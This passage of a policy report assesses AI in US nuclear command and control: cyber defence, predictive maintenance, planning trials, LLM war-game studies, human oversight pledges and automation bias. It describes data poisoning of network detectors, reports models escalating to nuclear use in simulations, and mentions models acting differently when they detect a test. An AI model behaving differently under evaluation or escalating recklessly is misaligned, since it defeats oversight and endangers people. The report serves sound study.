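Hays argues that AI tools could detect cyberattacks and recover from them faster than human operators, and points to DARPA's research on autonomous agents for cyber defence. The NC3 cybersecurity work that Scharre and Depp mention suggests that adoption has begun, but it doesn't show that the tools catch more intruders. To show that they do, testers would have to stage intrusions at times unknown to the defenders and count how many the tools caught, how quickly, and how many false alerts they raised on ordinary days.

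Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account. This gives some support, but it is a single success that the model's developer chose to publicise, with no count of frauds missed or honest payments flagged.

### Predicting which part will fail

Crews traditionally replace a part on a fixed schedule or after it breaks. With predictive maintenance, sensors record signs of wear, such as a bearing vibrating more each week, and a program estimates when the part will fail. The crew can then order a replacement and fit it at a convenient time.

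The benefit should appear as higher availability, the share of time that equipment works. Suppose a radar runs for 1,000 hours between failures and each repair takes 50 hours, partly because the crew has to wait for a spare. Its availability is 1,000/1,050, or 95.2%. If the program predicts half of the failures, and a planned replacement takes only 10 hours, the average stoppage falls to 30 hours and availability rises to 97.1%. But if the program also prompts one needless 10-hour replacement for every 1,000 hours of running, availability rises to only 96.2%, about half the gain.

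GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), which examined how the US armed services use predictive maintenance, also includes companies' own figures for their results. One airline claims that more than 95% of its maintenance prompts are valid, and another company estimates that it has cut disruptions by 30% to 50%. The airline's figure accounts for false prompts but not missed failures.

In 2002, the Pentagon told the services to start using predictive maintenance. Twenty years later, no service had fully adopted it on any of the weapon systems that GAO examined, and some Army officials still considered it somewhat experimental. Army and Navy officials gave examples of accidents it may have prevented on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 fighters, but acknowledged that their experience was limited and that they generally had no measures for judging results.

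The DoD Office of Inspector General had planned to check whether selected programmes met their cost and availability goals, but dropped that aim when it found that the services had not fully implemented the programmes.

As of January 2026, GAO listed 7 of its 16 recommendations as open, six of them about setting measures or monitoring results. The Navy has gone furthest, issuing guidance in April 2025 on reporting results every year and building a dashboard to track them, but the Marine Corps had not done the same. The Army expected to develop its measures in 2027. The services are building ways to measure gains in availability, but GAO reports no measured gain.

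Nuclear command and control presents further obstacles. The Navy's 2022 policy for ships and submarines allows exclusions for nuclear propulsion and ballistic missile systems. Small fleets also produce few failures for a program to learn from. If five radars of one type each lose a cooling pump every four years, the program gets about one example a year, whereas a large airline can collect hundreds from identical aircraft. Sudden electronic faults, like the chip failure behind the 1980 false alarms, may give no warning.

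Participants in a 2025 workshop nevertheless agreed that maintenance is among the safest and most useful places for AI in NC3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). This fits Lin's conditions of low stakes and time for review, since a wrong prediction usually wastes only a spare part and some labour. But the benefit is also modest, because predicting failures leaves more equipment working when a war begins but does nothing about the damage that follows.

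### Attackers with the same tools

The programs that help defenders find flaws also help attackers. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a critical flaw in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. He had no coding experience and took six hours with two free AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that autonomous agents had carried out a real intrusion that July. Both cases show that attacks now need less human skill, though neither target was a nuclear network, which an attacker would also have to reach.

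The finalists in DARPA's contest together found 86% of the flaws and repaired 68%. At those rates, defenders of a program with 20 exploitable flaws would find about 17 and repair about 14, leaving about 6 unrepaired.

| Outcome | Expected number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found and repaired | 13.6 |
| Found but not repaired | 3.6 |
| Not found | 2.8 |

An attacker who runs the same tools as the defenders, and so misses the same flaws, can find the 3.6 flaws that the defenders found but did not repair. If the defenders repaired everything they found, that attacker would find nothing. An attacker with different tools might still find some of the 2.8 flaws that the defenders missed, and may need only one. If each of the 20 flaws has an independent 68% chance of repair, the chance that the defenders repair all of them is 0.68²⁰, or about 1 in 2,200.

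The speed of repair therefore matters a great deal, and defenders have an advantage with software they control. They have the source code, which AI reads better than binary code, while an attacker may have only the binary. They can also search new software for flaws before anyone uses it. Most tasks in DARPA's contest imitated this by having the systems check a recent change. Anthropic reports that firms used one of its public models to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. By contrast, maintainers of open-source software had by then repaired 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them.

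The advantage is smaller for components that many organisations share. Team Atlanta found flaws in U-Boot, a program that starts up many small devices, and another finalist found flaws in Linux that could have let hackers cripple equipment in critical infrastructure. Attackers can read the code of both, and if a contractor builds such a component into a radio, they can search it for flaws for as long as the radio is in service.

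So far there is little sign that attackers have used the flaws found by Anthropic's models. VulnCheck counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two. It takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the number may be low because Anthropic tells maintainers privately and gives them time to repair a flaw before publishing it. The count also excludes flaws that attackers found themselves and kept secret. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding Mythos from the public gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic hoped.

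### What digital modernisation exposes

Age and isolation partly protect the existing nuclear command system. An intruder cannot use the internet to reach a computer that is not connected to it, and few outsiders know how to attack equipment that nobody else still uses. According to Hays, many components use analogue technology and are only now moving to digital designs. He expects the change to make them faster and more resilient, but also to create new weaknesses in cyberspace and in the supply of parts and software.

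According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants in the 2025 workshop noted that much of the American system is too old to run AI. Modernisation would therefore make automated defence possible, but it would also create much of the need for it. Testing a new network with and without an AI defender would show whether the defender helps, but planners also need to know whether the new network with its defender is safer than the old one it replaces.

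Predictive maintenance poses the same problem on a small scale. The software needs a steady flow of readings from the radar or radio, so engineers may have to connect equipment that had no outside link. Hardware that lets data out but not in can limit the risk, but crews must then install updates by hand.

Old equipment can be unsafe because it may contain flaws that nobody has looked for, and the engineers who understood it may have retired. Isolating it from networks also fails if a technician plugs in an infected laptop. Modernisation could lower the total risk if engineers search the new code for flaws before fielding it and keep the most important links separate from the rest.

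### When repairs and defences cause harm

An automated repair can introduce a new fault. If each repair has a 1% chance of adding a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault after 100 repairs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In equipment that carries launch orders, such a fault could stop a message from arriving or weaken the check on who sent it.

Engineers therefore have to test each repair on equipment identical to the real thing, and the flaw stays open while they do. Operators of power plants and other infrastructure already struggle with such tests because their equipment is heavily customised, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, thinks the contest's systems could help with this testing because they had to learn to check their own repairs. But these checks rely on existing tests, and they will miss a fault that appears only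 when, for example, a radio loses power halfway through a message.

Defensive software is also a target, and it often has access to everything it protects. The flaws Anthropic lists include two high-severity ones in Suricata, a program that watches networks for intruders, and three in the antivirus program ClamAV, also of high severity. The ClamAV flaws are in the code that unpacks compressed files for inspection, so an attacker could send a file that attacks the scanner when ClamAV opens it. A network without the scanner would not have this weakness.

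Machine learning gives attackers another way to compromise a system. The 2025 workshop's participants warned of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a program learns from. For instance, if an intruder gets into a network before the detector begins learning, the detector might learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal. If the same detector monitors every link, a deception that works on one works on all of them, much as a fault in shared routing software can disable every route. Using different detectors on different links reduces this danger but gives engineers more software to maintain and repair.

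### How the upkeep claims rank

Most of the results come from the organisations that fund, sell or use the systems. Outside firms checked part of Anthropic's findings.

| Claimed gain | Step on the evidence scale |
|---|---|
| AI systems find most planted flaws in source code and repair many of them | Shown in comparable systems, in DARPA's contest |
| Current models find real flaws in large numbers | Shown in comparable systems; maintainers had repaired about 12% of the open-source flaws reported to them |
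| Automated flaw-finding and repair make NC3 safer overall, although attackers have similar tools | Argued only |
| AI catches more intruders in NC3 networks | Argued only, by Hays; Scharre and Depp report that adoption has begun |
| Predictive maintenance reduces disruptions | Shown in comparable systems, by companies' own estimates |
| Predictive maintenance raises the availability of NC3 equipment | Argued only |
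| A modern digital network with automated defences is safer than old, isolated equipment | Argued only |

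## Generating options for planners and leaders

Once commanders judge that a launch is an attack, the president has to choose a response. Decision-support software summarises a situation, or proposes and compares options, for the person deciding. Conventional forces already use it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes systems that take in sensor reports, documents and messages, link them in one body of data, and give each user displays and suggestions suited to their job.

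### Summaries, options and target lists

A summary condenses many reports into a few facts. For a president, these might be the number of missiles, their likely targets, the time of impact and which of these are uncertain. For planners at Strategic Command, a daily summary could list the bombers, submarines and radio links that are ready. A summary can contain a false statement or leave out something important, and omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to check the original reports to find them.

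The best-known evidence comes from Maven, the data-fusion system that Northern Command has adopted. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that an Army corps's first experiment with Maven, in 2020, did not go especially well, but that in 2022 the corps used it to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The comparison measures staffing and does not show whether the targets were better chosen. By early 2026 every combatant command, including Strategic Command, had Maven licences, but this does not show that nuclear planners use the system.

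Software can also generate courses of action, which are plans for reaching a stated aim with particular forces. The user enters the aim, the available forces and the limits. The program combines weapons, routes and timings, discards combinations that break a limit, such as those that would leave an aircraft without enough fuel, and ranks the rest by measures such as risk. A president could then compare a small strike with a larger one by warheads used, expected deaths and forces remaining. Planners could build a new option faster when a crisis matched none of the prepared ones.

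Adaptive targeting revises a target list as conditions change. In an example from Saltini and colleagues, software would reorder the targets and the response options after a new missile launch is detected. A silo that has just fired may be empty, so a weapon aimed at it could go elsewhere. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, adds that software could keep track of which targets other weapons have already destroyed, which staff would struggle to do in a nuclear war.

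Vaddi also describes a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest. If the intelligence on its position is old, planners may assign two or three nuclear weapons to it. If each weapon had a 60% chance of destroying the launcher and they failed independently, three would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³). If fresher data raised each weapon's chance to 90%, one would do nearly as well. The gain could be larger, because weapons aimed at the same wrong place would all miss. Vaddi suggests that a conventional weapon already circling nearby might replace the nuclear ones, and that the United States might eventually need fewer nuclear weapons.

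Adaptive targeting software can wrongly mark a silo as destroyed, in which case its missile survives, or wrongly mark a destroyed silo as intact, which wastes a warhead and may kill people for no military purpose. If the software changes the target list after the briefing, the president's order may also cover targets that he or she never saw. Planners could freeze the list when the president gives the order, but that would give up part of the benefit of adaptive targeting.

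### The commanders' case

Strategic Command's leaders have publicly argued for decision support since at least 2024. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said that AI could help handle an overwhelming flow of sensor data and give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He ruled out letting AI make decisions, and called for research into risks including cascading effects between models and AI entering nuclear decisions indirectly. In his March 2025 statement to Congress, he went further and called AI "central" to modernising NC3, as Saltini and colleagues report. He listed data processing, faster sharing with allies and decision support as the main uses.

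His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, made a similar case in 2026. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports his view that decision-support and wargaming tools could quickly model missions to support leaders' objectives, and that AI could alert leaders to signs of change long before an analyst noticed them. But he said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into use, and complained that programmes often fail to mature.

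These arguments come from the organisation that would use the tools, and neither commander gave a measured result. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that adoption is already under way. They cite OpenAI's work with the three American nuclear weapons laboratories and Anthropic's tests of its models' performance and risks in the nuclear domain. Such laboratory research and risk evaluation is weak evidence of what Strategic Command's planners use.

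### The Air Force's planning trials

The closest public tests of option-generating software are the three Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials, which the US Air Force held in Las Vegas in 2025. The trials covered battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight.

| Trial | Task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable | No figures published | Planning seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
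| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some unworkable |
| DASH 3 | Produce complete courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% workable | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool |

The figures for the first trial are the Air Force's claims, reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* describes the task.

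In the second trial, six companies and a military team had two weeks to build tools. The developers watched crews work without help, and the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the software. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was as accurate as the human crews. It also reports that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

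Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, was more cautious. He told reporters that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, one fault was that they proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official account, since the crews' own plans may have contained as many errors. But 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, an officer would have to find 90 bad plans among each 300, and subtle faults take expertise to spot.

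The third trial, in September 2025, used operators from the United States, Canada and Britain and tools from seven teams, six of them from industry. The problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The Air Force scored the plans itself. Its account of the trial, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), gives the 97% and 48% figures and quotes the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output.

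Ohlund told Breaking Defense that several conditions favoured the software. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the computers had the advantage of not forgetting them. The trial used unclassified substitutes for the data that the crews knew from their jobs. The company with the best result had reworked every spreadsheet and text in the briefing package so that its program could read them. The organisers announced weather problems themselves because the simulation did not fully include them, although bad weather had exposed a fault in the second trial.

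The 97% figure is for the best of seven tools, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans it judged. Reporting only the best score tends to overstate that tool's true success rate. Suppose that all seven tools had a true success rate of 90% and that judges scored 30 plans from each. There would be a 76% chance that at least one tool would get 29 or more right, a score of about 97%. Even a true rate of 90% would be far above the operators' 48%, so the trial is still good evidence that software can beat people on unfamiliar planning problems with clean data. However, no tool was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

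### From air battles to nuclear plans

Part of this result should carry over to nuclear planning. Bombers need routes, fuel, escorts and arrival times whether their weapons are conventional or nuclear, and a program can check these limits the same way. Planners also have to keep one warhead's explosion from destroying the next to arrive. Both tasks involve calculations with right and wrong answers. Software is most useful for them in peacetime and in a slowly developing crisis, when staff have hours or days to adapt a plan and experts can review its proposals.

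The software's advantage over people would probably be smaller in nuclear planning than it was in Las Vegas. Nuclear planners are specialists who know their problems and data, while the DASH operators were not specialists and were unfamiliar with both. Getting data to the software may also be harder. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to using such tools to plan air sorties, which now takes 72 hours, is access to data rather than writing the software. Units keep much of the data a program would need in slides and home-made spreadsheets, and secrecy would make data on nuclear plans even harder to get.

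A president with minutes to choose has little use for a large number of options, and each added option is another chance for error. If each option has a 3% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, a set of ten has a 26% chance of containing at least one. Someone would have to check the whole set before the briefing, unless the software only filled in details of options that experts had already reviewed.

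The Air Force's judges scored whether a plan could work, but a president needs to know what would happen next, such as whether a limited strike would end the war or provoke a larger strike. No exercise can supply the correct answer, because no two nuclear powers have fought a war with nuclear weapons. A tool that scored 97% on feasibility might still rank the options badly.

### Language models as simulated leaders

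Several research groups have tested how language models handle such choices by having them play national leaders. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight countries over 14 days, with the same model playing all eight. Each day, every country chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting situations.

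They sorted the actions into six levels and gave level x a score of 2ˣ − 4.

| Level | Type of action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | De-escalation | −2 |
| 2 | Status quo | 0 |
| 3 | Posturing | 4 |
| 4 | Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| 5 | Violent escalation | 28 |
| 6 | Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A country's daily escalation score is the sum of the scores for its actions. One nuclear attack counts as much as 15 acts of posturing, so an average score cannot distinguish between them. All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear action about 7% of the time.

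Only one of these studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared models directly with people. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played a two-move crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated teams playing the same game, which had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did; for GPT-4 the figure was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but not on every measure. For example, they were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, whereas real advisers' characters would presumably matter.

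Newer models still escalate in games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. The actions came from a 30-step ladder that Payne numbered from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the steps. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

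Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for battlefield targets, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of accidents. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

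Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing models as advisers. They asked eight models to recommend one of a fixed set of actions in 151 situations written by experts, and repeated each version of a question five times with the answers in random order, for about 380,000 responses. In crisis situations, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of responses, and either threatening or using them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. Some of the researchers work at Scale AI, which develops military decision software.

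Part of the gap between Jensen and colleagues' figure of under 2% and Payne's 64% comes from how nuclear use is counted. If a model used nuclear weapons with probability 0.02 on each turn, the chance of at least one use in a 16-turn game, about the average length in Payne's tournament, would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the games themselves, in which a rival kept escalating and the model had to win or lose.

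### Small changes in the question

The answers in these studies also shift for reasons that should not matter to a planner. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, all five runs of the same crisis question gave the same answer only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asked only once would not see this variation. The answers also varied with the country named, with models choosing nuclear threats or use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

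Instructions to a language model can have the opposite of their intended effect. Lamparth and colleagues compared war games with and without a list of three presidential priorities, the last of which was to avoid escalation. Adding the list made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels and GPT-4 less likely to hold fire, perhaps because protecting American service members came first on the list.

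Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the role of strategic adviser to a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Also telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese, with the question still in English, gave 37%. Five other models recommended launching in most runs in every language. The prompt was deliberately amoral, presented the strike as a move in an academic game and made launching the winning move, so these rates do not predict real advice.

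Supporters can point out that the same sensitivity makes models easy to correct. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with a small model from the French company Mistral. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding fewer than 50 words asking it to consider ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such tools are premature. But a different addition of similar length, perhaps from a hurried officer, might raise the score. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always advised restraint would score well without being a good adviser.

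### A leader in a game and an adviser on a staff

Even a stable result from such a game would be weak evidence about decision support. A simulated leader must pick an action, usually with instructions to pursue its country's goals, and the researchers count its choices. An advisory tool might only summarize information or list options with their drawbacks. Its most harmful errors might be omitting an option or misestimating casualties, which none of these studies measured. A military would also give its tool particular documents, instructions and limits, and officers would review the results before a president saw them, though they might not reject bad advice.

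Restraint in a game is equally weak evidence that a tool would be safe. Models that detect a test may behave differently in real use, so results of either kind are harder to rely on. The companies have also released newer models since these studies, so the percentages describe earlier ones.

A better experiment would give two groups of experienced planners the same crisis, one with the tool and one without. Judges who did not know which group wrote each plan would count missing options, factual errors and unworkable plans. The organisers would need to repeat each question several times and include tight deadlines, because GPT-5.2's behaviour changed so much under them. The DASH trials had some of these features, but no public trial of this kind has used nuclear plans.

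### Whether faster processing gives leaders more time

Cotton's term "decision space" refers partly to time. Vaddi argues that saving a few minutes in analysing an attack matters a lot, because a president could use them to consider whether to strike at once or wait out the attack. The table divides a 30-minute missile flight into five stages. The timings are illustrative, as real ones are secret and would vary.

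| Stage | Minutes now | Minutes with software | What software cannot shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 1 | The wait until a satellite can see the rocket |
| Assessment | 6 | 4 | The wait until the missile comes within radar range |
| Conference | 7 | 5 | Officials reaching a telephone and talking |
| Decision | 9 | 15 | (receives the time saved) |
| Transmission and launch | 6 | 5 | Crews checking codes and carrying out the launch |

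The president's decision time is the flight time minus the time the other stages take. Here those stages fall from 21 minutes to 15, so the president has 15 minutes to decide instead of 9. Most of the saving comes from combining data faster and preparing the briefing while officials are still joining the call. Option-generating software saves little time because planners have already prepared the main options.

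The gain lasts only if nothing else changes. In the next table, "briefing" is the minute when the president's decision stage begins, and the deadline is the last minute an order can reach the crews in time to launch before impact.

| Situation | Briefing | Deadline | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute flight, present system | 15 | 24 | 9 minutes |
| 30-minute flight, with software | 10 | 25 | 15 minutes |
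| 24-minute flight, with software | 10 | 19 | 9 minutes |
| 15-minute flight, with software | 10 | 10 | None |
| 30-minute flight, with software, and a habit of deciding within 5 minutes | 10 | 25 | 5 minutes |

An adversary that shortened the flight by six minutes, for example by firing from closer, would cancel the whole gain. Correll lists hypersonic gliders and weapons that travel partly in orbit among the threats to American forces. A low-flying glider has a similar effect to a shorter flight, because ground radars detect it later and assessment takes longer. The software would still be worth having against such weapons, but it would reduce the president's loss of time rather than add to the time available now.

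Habit could use up the extra time even if the weapons didn't change. If a clear briefing arrives at minute 10 with a recommended option, advisers may come to expect an answer by minute 15. The president would then decide 10 minutes before the deadline, and nine minutes before the present system's deadline. Information that exposed a false alarm at minute 20 would arrive too late. The 1995 alert over the Norwegian rocket reportedly lasted about ten minutes, so waiting until the deadline could matter. A rule against sending orders before a set minute would protect the extra time, but commanders might resist it for fear of losing missiles or communications while they wait.

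Leaders can also gain time without software. The deadline exists because a first strike could destroy land-based missiles in their silos. A president willing to absorb that strike and respond with submarines can wait for hours, if the submarines and the means of reaching them survive. This would add far more time than faster processing, but it would mean losing many of the land-based missiles.

### Placing the planning claims

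The figures for the DASH trials come from the Air Force, which ran the trials and wants the tools. The public case for decision support in NC3 comes largely from Strategic Command.

| Claimed gain | Step on the evidence scale |
|---|---|
| Software lets far fewer staff process targeting data | Shown in comparable systems, by Maven; no public measure of accuracy |
| Software generates plans faster than people | Shown in comparable systems, in all three DASH trials |
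| Software's plans are more often workable | Shown in comparable systems, by the best tool in one trial; an earlier trial produced flawed plans |
| Decision support gives presidents better nuclear options | Argued only |
| Adaptive targeting makes nuclear target lists more accurate | Argued only |
| Language models give sound and consistent advice in nuclear crises | Argued only; tests found inconsistent answers |
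| Faster processing gives leaders more time to decide | Argued only |

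## Whether human operators catch the machine's errors

Most of the gains claimed for warning, assessment and planning assume that a person will stop the software's wrong outputs. Governments have promised to keep people in these roles. That promise requires a person to approve an action, but an officer can fulfil it by approving whatever the screen shows.

### What governments have promised

General Cotton's March 2025 statement to Congress, *Testimony of General Anthony J. Cotton*, contains the broadest American promise to keep a person in the loop. The promise covers any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about beginning or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends it to warnings, assessments and options. Cotton did not define "critical", so it is unclear whether the promise covers a program that removes false missile tracks. He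 also said that AI would "accelerate" human decisions, which could leave people less time to check its output.

The joint statement by the United States and China is much narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's official summary included the same point. A president who ordered a strike because of a false AI assessment would not have violated this statement.

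In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies). The section sets no tests or penalties. It does not restrict AI in warning or planning, and names both as opportunities.

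In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would go further by banning the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not adopt a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier.

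| Step | Strategic Command, 2025 | US and China, 2024 | US law, fiscal 2025 | Senate draft's nuclear ban, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor tracks | Only if "critical" | No | No | No |
| Judging an attack | Yes | No | No | No |
| Preparing options and targets | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deciding to use weapons | Yes | Yes | Takes for granted that the president decides | Yes |
| Validating and carrying out the order | Yes | No | Yes | Only the decision to launch or detonate |

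According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials say that people must always be in "or at least on the loop". Keeping people on the loop is the weaker promise, because a person supervising a system that can act without approval has to notice an error in time to stop it, while a person in the loop can prevent an action by doing nothing.

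### How much a human check improves accuracy

Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases. The operator catches a share c of these errors, but also wrongly overrules a share f of the machine's correct outputs. Then

total error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The term e(1 − c) is the share of cases in which the operator leaves a machine error uncorrected, and (1 − e)f is the share in which the operator replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The figures below are illustrative.

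| Machine error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overruled | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (no human check) | None | 1.0% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 1.04% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.35% |

The operator who catches 95% of errors does slightly more harm than good, because an operator who generally distrusts the machine also overrules it more often when it is right. The total counts false alarms and misses equally, so a commander would need to apply the formula to each separately.

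A more accurate machine can also raise the total error rate if its operator becomes less vigilant. If engineers halve the machine's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, but the operator then catches 50% of its errors instead of 90%, the total error rate rises from 0.2% to 0.35%. The operator would have to catch about 80% to keep the total at 0.2%. There is some evidence that people do become less vigilant. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

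An operator cannot catch errors that never appear on the screen. If half of the machine's errors never appear there, an operator who catches 90% of the visible ones catches only 45% of all errors, and the total error rate is about 0.65%.

History provides only a rough estimate of c, the rate at which people catch false alarms in nuclear warning. People caught all four of the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. The chance of four catches in a row is c⁴, which falls to 5% when c is about 47%, so the record is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from about 47% to 100%. The record also mixes two countries and several kinds of equipment, and it is subject to survivorship bias, because we would probably not be in a position to study it if people had missed one of the four.

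### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether the aircraft in each picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. After most answers, a supposed team member recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized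 whether the advice was right.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

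Half the advice was right, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who is open to influence than about who misses errors.

Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

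| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets clearly did better, and the gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the gap, but the public sample took the test in 2022, before most people had much experience of AI tools. The cadets were also volunteers from a single course. Kahn and colleagues, one of whom works at West Point, acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

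Putting 8.3% into the formula gives a catch rate of about 92% for trained officers, which is too high even for the experiment because the 8.3% counts only people who changed their answer. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI would also have let the error through. The advice in the experiment was also wrong half the time. A warning system that crews had used for years would rarely be wrong, and the 2016 review suggests that they would then check it less carefully.

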